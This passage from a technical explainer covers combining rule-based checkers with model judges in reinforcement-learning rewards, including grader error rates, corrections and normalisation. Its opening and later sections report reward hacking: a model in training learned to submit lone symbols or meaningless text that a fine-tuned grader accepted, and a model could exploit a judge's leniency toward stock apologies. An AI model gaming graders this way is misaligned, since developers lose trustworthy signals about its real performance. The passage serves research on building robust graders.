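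To improve the second grader, they then fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 verification examples. On the answers that the rule had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Training with the fine-tuned grader nevertheless gave a worse result than training with the original one. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The model in training had learned to submit a lone symbol or meaningless text, which the fine-tuned grader accepted as correct. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6, barely above the rule alone, and accuracy later collapsed.

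The design of the cascade helps explain this failure. The rule correctly rejected the meaningless answers, but the cascade sends every rejected answer to the model, which may then wrongly accept it.

Two other training sets showed the same pattern. The table shows the best result from each run, using the maths average for the first two sets and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for the third. General-verifier is a small model that other researchers fine-tuned to check answers.

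| Training data | Before training | Rule alone | Cascade with general-verifier | Cascade with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned graders are especially easy to exploit. The table supports a narrower claim, since general-verifier was also fine-tuned and beat the rule on all three sets with no sign of exploitation. But when the researchers tested graders directly on deliberately bad answers, general-verifier accepted many of them, and so did the small model before fine-tuning. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find answers that would fool general-verifier. If so, the same cascade could fail when used to train a stronger model.

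The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did better and accepted hardly any of the bad answers. The reward from its cascade stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout a training run on DeepscaleR. This is one run with one such grader, but it suggests that graders are easier to exploit when they write out their reasoning.

A cascade makes sense for rubric items such as the refund, where a correct answer can take many forms, but it would mostly do harm for the word limit. An accurate word counter has no false negatives to correct, so the second grader could only overturn correct rejections. If it passed response D, the only notice over the limit, D's reward would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, the highest in the group.

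## How model judges score the subjective items

To score the tone of a recall notice, a model judge receives a prompt containing the notice, the rubric item, and instructions for formatting the verdict so that a program can read it. Systems differ in what else the prompt includes, what kind of score the judge gives, and how many items it scores at once.

### What the judge receives

The simplest version is in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that writes and refines rubrics automatically. Its judge receives the response and the text of a single item, without the original prompt, so every item must be self-contained. "The next steps are clear" would fail because it doesn't specify which steps the customer needs. A self-contained item would be something like "the notice tells customers to stop using the product and explains how to claim the refund". *Rubricon* also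 advises leaving out subjective items that a simple judge can't grade reliably. This is sensible, but it could easily remove tone from the rubric altogether.

Most other systems give the judge the prompt. In RLR3, Yu and colleagues also give it a written reference. They withhold references from the extractor, but the judge needs one to decide whether different wording has the same meaning.

Gunjal and colleagues measured how much such information helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. During training, a judge gave each response one overall rating. The table shows the trained models' scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

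| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer adds almost 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about 4 more. A rubric made without a reference helps about as much as the reference alone, so a large part of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. A tone item has no correct answer, so the judge has to rely more on its own standards.

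### What the judge returns

The simplest output is pass or fail, which forces the judge to round. In the recall notice example, the judge gave half a point to A for each of tone and clarity, to C for tone, and to D for clarity. A lenient pass-or-fail judge would pass all of these, giving A a reward of 1 and the other three 0.8. A strict judge would fail them, giving B 0.8 and the others 0.6. The lenient judge would therefore favour A, the accurate but flat notice, and the strict judge would favour B, the one with the wrong refund, although they disagree only about whether half a point counts as a pass.

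Yu et al. and Weng et al. avoid this by allowing scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the middle score is broad. In RLR3 it can mean that the response is partly correct, incomplete or slightly wrong, so a notice with one cold sentence and a notice with no apology might both get 0.5 for tone. A scale from 0 to 10 allows finer distinctions, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 is undefined unless the prompt describes the levels.

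A judge can also return a probability. A language model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" before it produces either word, and a program can read those numbers. A notice that barely passes might get 0.55 and an obviously calm one 0.98. Tkachenko and colleagues approximate this probability by asking for each verdict three times and averaging, so an item can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Both methods measure the judge's confidence in its verdict rather than how well the text meets the criterion, so a lukewarm apology can score close to 1 if the judge is confident that it passes.

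### One item at a time or all at once

Weng and colleagues have the judge score each item in a separate call. The developer can then see every score, and a good impression of the tone can't influence the score for clarity. However, the judge has to process the same response again for every item. Weng and colleagues also point out that separate scores can miss how items interact, particularly when all the responses are fairly good.

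RLR3 uses one call but asks for a separate record for each item, with a short rationale and a score. This keeps the item scores without making the judge reread the same text for each one. The verdicts are no longer independent, since the judge can see its earlier verdicts as it writes each new one. The output is also more fragile because a program has to parse it, and 1.4% of outputs did not follow the required structure before Yu and colleagues trained their judge.

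VerIF goes further and has the judge give one score for all the non-mechanical constraints together. The score is 1 if the response satisfies every one of these constraints and 0 otherwise. In the recall notice example, only B has full marks for both tone and clarity, so a strict judge would give B a 1 and the rest a 0. C, which has no clear next steps, would get the same score as D, which has a good tone and fairly clear steps.

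A single verdict on all the items loses more information as the number of items grows. The prompts that Peng and colleagues used for training contain 6.2 constraints on average, and 77.7% of all constraints go to the judge, or about 4.8 per prompt. Suppose a response has a 0.8 probability of satisfying each of these, independently of the others. The probability that it satisfies them all is 0.8^4.8, or about 34%. The other 66% of responses get 0 whether they missed one constraint or four. If the probability per constraint is only 0.5, fewer than 4% of responses pass. More than half of all groups of 16, the size used in VerIF, would then contain no passing response, and the judge's verdict would have no effect on how the responses in those groups are ranked. Real constraints aren't independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but the model clearly learns least from a single verdict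 on the prompts that are hardest for it.

A developer can also give the judge the whole rubric and have it weigh the items itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge sees every item with its importance label and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation instead averages the item scores using fixed weights. They trained the same model with each method on medical and science prompts. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond over a judge with no rubric. The team describes fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret, and leaves the choice to the developer.

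The experiment doesn't show whether the judge weighs the items better than a formula does, because the scoring scales also differed. The implicit judge had ten levels to choose from, while the explicit one had only pass or fail for each item. Weights may not matter much anyway, since removing the importance labels in a separate test raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the comparison of the finished models, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect its preferences. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice science test, which is less exposed to this problem.

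The wording of some items could also have hurt the explicit version. Gunjal and colleagues gave credit for satisfying a "pitfall" item, assuming that it described a mistake avoided. But their instructions for writing medical rubrics called for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describe the mistake itself. One published example describes a response that fails to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. A judge that reads this item literally would mark it satisfied when the warning is missing, and the formula would add credit for the omission. A judge that rates the whole response only has to treat the omission as a fault. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical items, so if many of them reached the judge in this form, they could account for part of the difference.

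Another drawback of implicit aggregation in a hybrid reward is that it produces no item scores for a checker's results to replace. If the judge receives the full recall rubric, it goes back to counting words. The developer can withhold the three checkable items and ask for a single rating of tone and clarity, but a rating of 5 then doesn't show which of the two lowered the score.

### A score for the whole response

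Weng and colleagues keep the item scores and add a separate overall grade. In another call, the judge receives only the prompt and the response, without the rubric, and returns a number from 0 to 10, which the system divides by 10. They intend this grade to cover qualities of the whole response, such as coherence, usefulness and the balance between competing demands. For example, a recall notice could pass both judged items, calm tone and clear next steps, but put the safety warning after four sentences of apology, and many customers would stop reading before they reached it.

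The table shows how two judges scored on RewardBench v2 with each method and with both combined, before any checkers were added.

| Judge | Rubric only | Overall grade only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.2 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 |

Both judges did best with the combination. The weaker judge did better with the rubric than without it, while the stronger judge did worse. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar when judges of different sizes compared good medical answers with deliberately worsened versions. A rubric helped every judge, but it helped the smaller ones most. A strong judge may already account for most of what the rubric contains, and a list of items can make it miss unlisted faults.

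The gain from combining the rubric score with the overall grade could come simply from having a second score. Rubric scores built from three-level items often tie, and any second score will break some of those ties. Averaging two scores also cancels some random error, even if both measure the same thing. Averaging two overall grades, or two rubric scores, would show how much of the gain comes from these effects alone.

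Weng and colleagues phase out the overall grade over the first 800 steps of training. Early on, responses to the same prompt differ widely in general quality, and the grade separates them well. Later the responses become more alike, and specific items separate them better. This explanation is plausible, though Weng and colleagues did not systematically test other schedules. Phasing out the grade may also reduce bias, since the biases Wolfe lists, such as the preference for longer answers, can most easily affect a judge's answer to an overall question.

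### Making a judge accurate enough

Peng and colleagues trained the same Tulu 3 model with four different judges. The table gives the results on three instruction-following tests. IFEval uses constraints that programs can check, Multi-IF extends this to several languages and multi-turn conversations, and CFBench covers a broader range of constraints.

| Judge used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
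|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, non-reasoning | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B, the same 7B model after fine-tuning | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70.0 |

The reasoning judge QwQ-32B beats the non-reasoning 72B judge by 7.6 points on IFEval, despite being less than half the size. The 7B reasoning judge does as well as the 72B one, which also suggests that reasoning matters more than size here. In the pilot test on style and content, the two larger judges were only 3 points apart. Peng and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more when the judge gives a single verdict, because it has to work through several constraints first. If so, a non-reasoning judge might do better with one item at a time.

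These results need some caution because Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep, which probably inflates the IFEval scores a little. On CFBench, the four judges are within 2 points of one another. The VerIF judge also scores format constraints, and some of the constraints sent to it concern paragraph counts or required sentences. This may partly explain why a judge of subjective constraints matters so much on a test of mechanical ones.

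Peng and colleagues made IF-Verifier-7B by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. QwQ-32B wrote step-by-step assessments of about 130,000 responses from six models, and the 7B model was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between the 7B model and QwQ-32B on IFEval and most of it on Multi-IF. The method avoids the cost of human labels, but the small model also learns the larger one's mistakes, and QwQ-32B had picked the better response in fewer than half of the pilot's style and content pairs.

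Yu and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning. Several frontier models scored each response against its rubric, and the median score for each item became the label. The judge received one reward for output in the correct format and another for the share of items on which it matched the labels. Its written reasoning was neither rewarded nor penalized. The same model also works as the extractor, so the training covered both jobs. The table shows the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out responses.

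| Version of the model | Extracted values | Judged items | All items | Responses with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

The rise from 71.7% to 95.0% overstates how much the model improved as a judge. About 61% of the test items require extracting a value, and the rest require a judgment. The untrained model scored 91.5% on the first kind and 77.0% on the second, for a weighted average of about 86%, some 14 points above its overall score of 71.7%. That gap roughly matches the 18% of cases in which it failed to follow the routing tag, a failure that training eliminated. On judged items alone, accuracy rose by 16 points, nearly all of it from supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of other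 models, so a mistake that most of the panel makes counts as correct.

The last column is lower than the one before it because a response has several items, and the model can score any of them wrong. The test responses have 3.15 items on average. If each item has a 0.95 probability of being scored correctly and errors are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.95^3.15, or about 85%. The measured figure is slightly higher, at 87.3%, because some confusing responses cause two or more errors. A 5% error rate on 3,148 items means about 157 wrong scores, but only 127 responses have at least one error. The same calculation predicts 35% for the untrained model, which got 51.9%, presumably because a model that misreads its instructions tends to get several items wrong at once.

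The medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 items per response, and at that length the product falls to about 68%. Whether this matters depends on the protocol, because one wrong score moves an equally weighted average of many items only slightly but can flip a single all-or-nothing verdict.

The recall notice has only five items, and a small scoring mistake is enough to change what the model learns. The judge gives eight scores, two for each of the four responses. At 93.1% accuracy, all eight are right only 56% of the time. If the judge gives A's tone 0 instead of 0.5, A's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the same as C's and D's, and its advantage drops from +1 to −0.58. Training then reinforces only B, which has the wrong refund.

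### What judging costs

An accurate judge can easily become the slowest part of training. VerIF samples 16 responses to each of 32 prompts at every step, or 512 responses in total. QwQ-32B takes about 180 seconds to judge them on eight H800 GPUs, roughly 80% of the whole step, mainly because it writes long chains of reasoning. IF-Verifier-7B takes about 120 seconds on a single GPU, a twelfth of the computing time, and Peng and colleagues note that more GPUs would make it faster. Using it instead of QwQ-32B loses 4.5 points on IFEval, so the choice depends on the budget.

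Weng and colleagues also process 512 responses per step, each with two model-based scores. A step takes 313 seconds with rule-based rewards alone and 563 seconds when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges the responses after the model has finished writing them all. Judging some responses while the model is still writing others cuts this to 449 seconds. Switching to the faster Qwen3-30B-A3B cuts it further to 337 seconds, only 8% more than without a judge. These times don't account for the extra hardware, as the judge ran on its own 16 GPUs, the same number used for training. The faster judge is also less accurate, scoring 78.1 on RewardBench v2 against 85.1 for the slower one when rubric, overall grade and checkers are combined.

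A developer can also reserve the judge's reasoning for the items that matter most. Weng and colleagues turn reasoning off for items with a weight of 1 or 2, and they saw no noticeable loss in early trials. Scoring some items with programs also reduces the number of judge calls. With one call per item, 512 recall notices would take 2,560 calls if the judge scored all five items, but only 1,024 if it scored just tone and clarity.

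## What a score from each grader means

The reward for a recall notice averages five scores between 0 and 1 that don't all measure the same kind of thing. Response A's 1 for length means that it passes the length check, and anyone who counts the words by the same rule will get the same result. Its 0.5 for tone could mean that the notice contains half of what the item asks for, such as an apology in otherwise cold prose, or that the judge can't tell whether the tone passes.

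A developer can try to tell whether a 0.5 means partial credit or doubt by running the judge several times and allowing only pass or fail. The 0.5 probably meant partial credit if the verdict never changes, and doubt if the notice passes about half the time. The difference matters in training because the model has to write a better apology to earn more partial credit, but may only have to make the apology more conspicuous to remove doubt.

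### Scores that are probabilities

*Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model judge with a trained classifier that returns the probability that a response satisfies a subjective constraint, such as a required style. Programs score the other constraints as 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average of all the scores. A grader is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses satisfy the constraint. For example, about 70 of every 100 responses scored 0.7 for tone should have the required tone. If the classifier is calibrated, the reward equals the expected share of constraints that the response satisfies.

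The classifier's training labels leave some doubt about whether its score measures how well a response satisfies a constraint. To avoid human labelling, Ren and colleagues add constraints to an instruction one at a time. They label the response written after a constraint is added as satisfying it, and the response written just before as violating it. But a model may write a calm recall notice without being asked, or miss the tone when the prompt asks for it. Strictly speaking, the classifier learns to predict whether the prompt contained the constraint. This usually coincides with whether the response satisfies it, and Ren and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between their labels and human annotation.

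The grader's training data also contain equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so its probabilities incorporate a 50% prior that a response satisfies the constraint. A score of 0.7 therefore means the evidence in the text favours a pass by 7 to 3. Suppose the model being trained already gets the tone right in 90% of its notices. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by 7 to 3 gives odds of 21 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95. If the model gets the tone right only 20% of the time, the same score should mean a probability of about 0.37.

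### Scores that are comparisons

In OpenRS, the system from *Open Rubric System*, a judge scores a response relative to another response. The judge lists the differences between the two, writes weighted criteria for that pair, and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion, where positive numbers favour the response being scored. The preference score is the weighted average of the verdicts.

OpenRS picks one response at random from a group of 16 as the reference and compares the other 15 with it, which takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Suppose half a point on the recall notice's judged items equals one step on the OpenRS scale, and both items count equally. If A is the reference, B scores +1, D scores +0.5 and C scores −0.5. If B is the reference, A scores −1, D scores −0.5 and C scores −1.5. D's score changes sign only because the reference changed.

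Subtracting the group's average removes this shift, so the choice of reference doesn't affect the advantages in this simplified example. Real verdicts are less consistent because the judge writes new criteria for each pair. It might compare D with A on warmth and C with A on the missing instructions, so even two scores from the same group can be based on different rubrics.

OpenRS adds the checkers' results to the preference score s:

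R = s + γ·(φ_1 + … + φ_n)

Each φ is +1 if the response passes a check and −1 if it fails, and γ is a fixed weight. Passing a check instead of failing it adds 2γ to a response's score, whichever response serves as the reference. The meaning of the preference score does depend on the reference, so the developer has to decide how much a check should count relative to a comparison when choosing γ. Since OpenRS adds up the checks instead of averaging them, programs have twice as much influence on a prompt with six checks as on a prompt with three.

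A model judge is more accurate when it compares two responses than when it scores each one separately. Averaged across four tests, Qwen3-235B-A22B picked the better response in 89.4% of cases when comparing the two and 86.1% when scoring each alone. Those tests consist of pairs, which suits the comparison method. In a training experiment, using pairwise comparisons also gave a higher average over five benchmarks (71.3 against 69.4), though about half of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2.

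### How errors shrink a real difference

Two graders that both return a plain pass or fail can still differ in what a pass is worth, because they make mistakes at different rates. Let p be the share of responses that truly satisfy an item. The grader passes these responses with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is its false-negative rate. It passes the others with probability FPR, its false-positive rate. The share of responses that it passes is

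p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·p

When the true pass rate p rises, the observed pass rate rises by only 1 − FPR − FNR times as much, where FPR and FNR are the grader's false positive and false negative rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for training with a single pass-or-fail reward.

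An illustrative judge has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.10, while an illustrative checker has rates of 0.02 and 0.08. Any change in the true share of notices that meet a criterion is multiplied by 0.70 in the judge's pass rate and by 0.90 in the checker's. If training raises the true share with the right tone from 50% to 70%, the judge's pass rate rises from 55% to 69%, or 14 points instead of 20. If the true share with the correct refund rises by the same amount, the checker's pass rate rises from 47% to 65%, or 18 points.

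The factor also applies to individual responses. This judge gives an average of 0.90 to notices with the right tone and 0.20 to those with the wrong tone, so getting the tone right adds 0.70 to the average score. Getting the refund right adds 0.90. The rubric gives the two items equal weight, but the model gains 29% more from a correct refund than from the right tone.

A grader with a factor of zero gives no information about the item, and one with a negative factor rewards failures more than successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026) in which the factor sets the speed of learning. In this analysis, the model drifts at a factor of zero, and its performance collapses below zero. Rad and colleagues' experiments on code agreed with the analysis, but also showed that the type of error matters. At a factor of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most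 of the grader's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

The formula assumes that the error rates depend only on whether the response satisfies the item. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and note that real graders can violate it. A judge that passes any notice beginning "We sincerely apologise" has a higher FPR for notices with that opening than for the rest.

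### Error rates measured so far

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many kinds of grader in their October 2026 survey. The table lists the cases where they give both rates, and the factor calculated from those rates. The figures for MATH-500, a set of maths problems, come from Cai and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the reward model, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rubric judge against a panel of frontier models.

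| Grader | Test material | FPR | FNR | Factor | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 2025 |
| Language model, not named in the survey | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2025 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers including artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2026 |
| Weak rubric judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | 2026 |
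| Weak rubric judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 2026 |

Rules usually reject too much and language models usually accept too much, but AceMath-7B-RM is a model that errs heavily toward rejecting. Programs can also be too lenient. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short coding problems, accept 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although inspection found only about half of those samples to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the grader checks and who built it, which seems right. Only the last two rows of the table concern rubric items, so they are the best guide to a judge of tone or clarity, but the judge in those rows was chosen for being weak.

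An average false positive rate (FPR) can also hide inputs on which a judge nearly always fails. When responses consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, o1 wrongly passed 6.0% of them on average and GPT-4o passed 14.6%, but Qwen2.5-72B passed 66.8% and Llama-3-70B passed 80.6%. All four models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the gap between them is still a reason to measure the judge that a pipeline will use.

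Some published figures are easy to mistake for a checker's false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of correct answers it rejects. One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, but that is a share of the rejections, not of the correct answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly, a checker with an FNR of 10% and no false positives rejects 80 correct answers and all 200 wrong ones. The 80 correct answers make up 29% of the rejections. Using 29% as the FNR would make the checker look almost three times as bad as it is.

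### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Once a developer knows the error rates, there are two natural ways to correct a score s of 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues derive an unbiased correction by running the error formula backwards:

corrected score = (s − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

For the illustrative judge, a pass becomes 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.20/0.70 = −0.29. Both values fall outside the item's range of 0 to 1, but the corrected scores are right on average. They average 1 for a notice with the right tone, which passes 90% of the time, and 0 for a notice with the wrong tone, which passes 20% of the time.

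The other correction replaces the verdict with the probability that the response satisfies the item, given that verdict. This is the posterior probability, and it depends on p. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

p·(1 − FNR) / (p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR)

If p is 0.5, a pass from the judge becomes 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82, and a fail becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80) = 0.11. The table compares both corrections for both graders.

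| Grader | Correction | Fail | Pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | Unbiased | −0.29 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Judge | Posterior | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Checker | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checker | Unbiased | −0.02 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Checker | Posterior | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The unbiased correction gives the less reliable grader the larger gap between pass and fail scores, while the posterior gives it the smaller one. Grading errors shrink the true differences, and the unbiased correction restores them on average by widening the gap. The correction also amplifies the errors, doubling the variance of the judge's score and raising the checker's by less than a quarter. With a denominator of 0.2, the gap would be 5, and a single wrong verdict could outweigh the rest of the rubric. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a small denominator can make training unstable.

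The unbiased correction works well for quantities that average over many verdicts, because the extra noise then mostly cancels. A developer should use it to check whether a new checkpoint gets the tone right more often. It also preserves the rubric's intended weights over a long training run, since satisfying either item is worth 1 on average.

The posterior suits a decision about one response, such as choosing which of four notices to send, because it is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. As a training reward, though, it shrinks the judged items twice, once through the judge's errors and again through the correction. Getting the tone right is then worth 0.71 × 0.70, or about 0.49, while getting the refund right is worth 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.81. Training on this reward therefore favors improving refunds over improving tone.

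In the recall notice example, B, the notice with the wrong refund, still scores higher than A after either correction. With the strict pass-or-fail judge, B's lead of 0.20 becomes 0.35 after the unbiased correction and 0.10 after the posterior correction. Better estimates of tone and clarity don't determine how much a correct refund should count.

The posterior also changes as the model improves. When p reaches 0.9, the posterior after a fail from the judge is 0.53, because most of the notices the judge fails now have the right tone. The gap between a pass and a fail shrinks from 0.71 to 0.45. A developer who still uses p = 0.5 would punish the model too heavily for fails that are mostly the judge's mistakes. The unbiased correction avoids this problem because it doesn't use p.

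GRPO can cancel much of either correction. Subtracting the FPR shifts every response's score by the same amount, so this has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's average. With only one grader, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the stretch too. Cai and colleagues therefore insert their corrected values after that step, where they can still affect the update. In a hybrid reward, part of the correction survives normalisation because the judge's scores are stretched by a factor of 1.43 and the checker's by 1.11. Only the ratio between those factors changes the graders' relative weight.

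Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the FNR. It multiplies the update by FNR after a pass and by FNR − 1 after a fail. With an FNR of 0.10, these weights are 0.10 and −0.90, so responses that truly satisfy the item have an average weight of zero, and the model learns by making the other responses less likely. This avoids the division that makes the unbiased version noisy. But the correction wouldn't help put two graders on one scale, because the gap between its pass and fail weights is always 1.

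### Measuring a grader's error rates

Both corrections need error rates, which a developer can only get by comparing verdicts with labels from people who apply the item carefully. Rubrics written for single prompts together contain thousands of different items, so labelling each one separately is impractical. It is more realistic to pool similar items and label one sample from each group, such as tone, clarity and extracted amounts.

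*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains why a random sample gives a poor estimate of how often a grader detects defects. If 20 of every 1,000 responses have a clear defect, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Drawing a fixed number from each class, such as 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects, gives a usable estimate for each. The developer must then reweight the classes before estimating an overall pass rate or accuracy, because defects are much rarer in real use than in this sample.

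Even 40 responses per class give only a rough estimate of a judge's factor. With 40 satisfying and 40 failing notices, the 95% interval for the illustrative judge's factor runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.85, so the unbiased correction could multiply the spread of the judge's scores by anything from 1.2 to 1.8. With 400 of each, that multiplier's range narrows to about 1.3 to 1.5. A developer with only a small labelled sample might do better to leave the scores uncorrected, or at least to avoid precise-looking weights.

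People also have to agree on what the item means. Jarmak gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 responses and agree on 90. If they had passed responses independently at that rate, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If experts can't agree on whether a notice is calm, the judge's false positive rate depends on which expert supplied the labels.

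An older system, *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), learned the whole mapping from a model's scores to human ratings. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with an IT support assistant, eight on qualities such as conciseness and citations and the ninth on the user's overall satisfaction. A small neural network used the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to all the possible answers to predict how a particular human rater would answer. The researchers trained the network on 741 sets of ratings for synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 real ones.

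On a scale from 1 to 4, the typical error in predicting overall satisfaction fell from 0.90 to 0.42. The original error was worse than that from giving every conversation the average rating, which is 0.82. Adjusting only the model's answer to the overall question reduced the error to 0.78, so most of the improvement came from also using the other eight answers. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated on synthetic conversations. When the network assigned a rating a 30% chance, raters chose it about 30% of the time.

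The network was well calibrated but didn't rank the real conversations well, as its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with actual satisfaction. At the extreme, a grader that gives every notice a 0.6 for tone is calibrated if 60% of them have the right tone, but its identical scores have no effect on GRPO training. Hashemi and colleagues also didn't test their network on text from a model trained to score well on it, and they warn that a score may stop working once it becomes a target.

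### Agreement between judges isn't accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to run several judges and treat agreement as a sign that they are right. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use agreement to decide which rubric items to keep. For each item, they count the responses on which all the judges give the same verdict and calculate

(1 + number of unanimous verdicts) / (2 + number of responses)

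An item with unanimous verdicts on 18 of 20 responses scores 19/22, or 0.86. An item with unanimous verdicts on two of two scores only 0.75, because two responses are weak evidence. The system drops items below a threshold and takes a majority vote on the rest.

This filter raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, so agreement between judges is informative, though some of the gain probably comes from dropping items that are hard to judge. Despite the system's name, the filter doesn't calibrate scores in the sense used here, because it doesn't estimate how often a passed item is actually satisfied. Chen and colleagues describe consistent application as "necessary but not sufficient" for experts to endorse an item. They add that with only two judges, the method gives no independent signal about an item.

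Judges can agree because they share a mistake. Two judges that pass every notice agree 100% of the time, as Jarmak points out, but they can't tell a calm notice from an insulting one. Suppose three judges each have an FPR of 0.20. A majority vote has an FPR of about 0.10 if their errors are independent, but 0.20 if they always make the same errors, even though they then agree perfectly. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an estimate that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Han and Kim found that clarifying disputed rubric items made judges agree more with each other about news summaries but didn't detectably change their agreement with experts.

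### Why calibration drifts during training

A grader's error rates on a labelled sample may not hold during training, because training is meant to change the responses. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a grader that had no reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. That experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that checkers with a reference drift similarly. They do report a case from rubric training, in which the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge.

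Drift does the most harm when it is uneven across responses. Suppose the judge's FPR stays at 0.20 for most notices but reaches 0.50 for those that open with a stock apology. Among notices with the wrong tone, the stock opening then raises the average score by 0.30. Subtracting the group's average doesn't remove this bonus, because only some responses receive it. The model learns to use the opening more often, which also raises the judge's overall FPR. A correction based on the original sample won't account for that increase.

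The developer can detect this only by labelling new responses as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Jarmak would also recalibrate whenever the rubric, response format or judge model changes, and include ordinary responses in each new sample. If people review only the responses the graders disagree on, they will never see the notices that every grader wrongly passed.

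## Normalising the two signals within a group

A grader's error rates show how much to trust its scores. In group-relative training, its influence on the model also depends on how much those scores vary within a group.

Suppose a developer averages each grader's items and adds the two averages with equal weights. The recall notices then get these rewards and GRPO advantages:

| Response | Checkers' average | Judge's average | Sum | Advantage |
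|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.39 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 | −0.28 |

B ranks first even though its refund is wrong. A and B tied in the plain average of all five items because the checked items made up three-fifths of that reward instead of half. The judge and the checkers have the same stated weight here, but the gap between the best and worst notice is 0.75 on the judge's scale and only 0.33 on the checkers', with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.17.

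### Spread as a hidden weight

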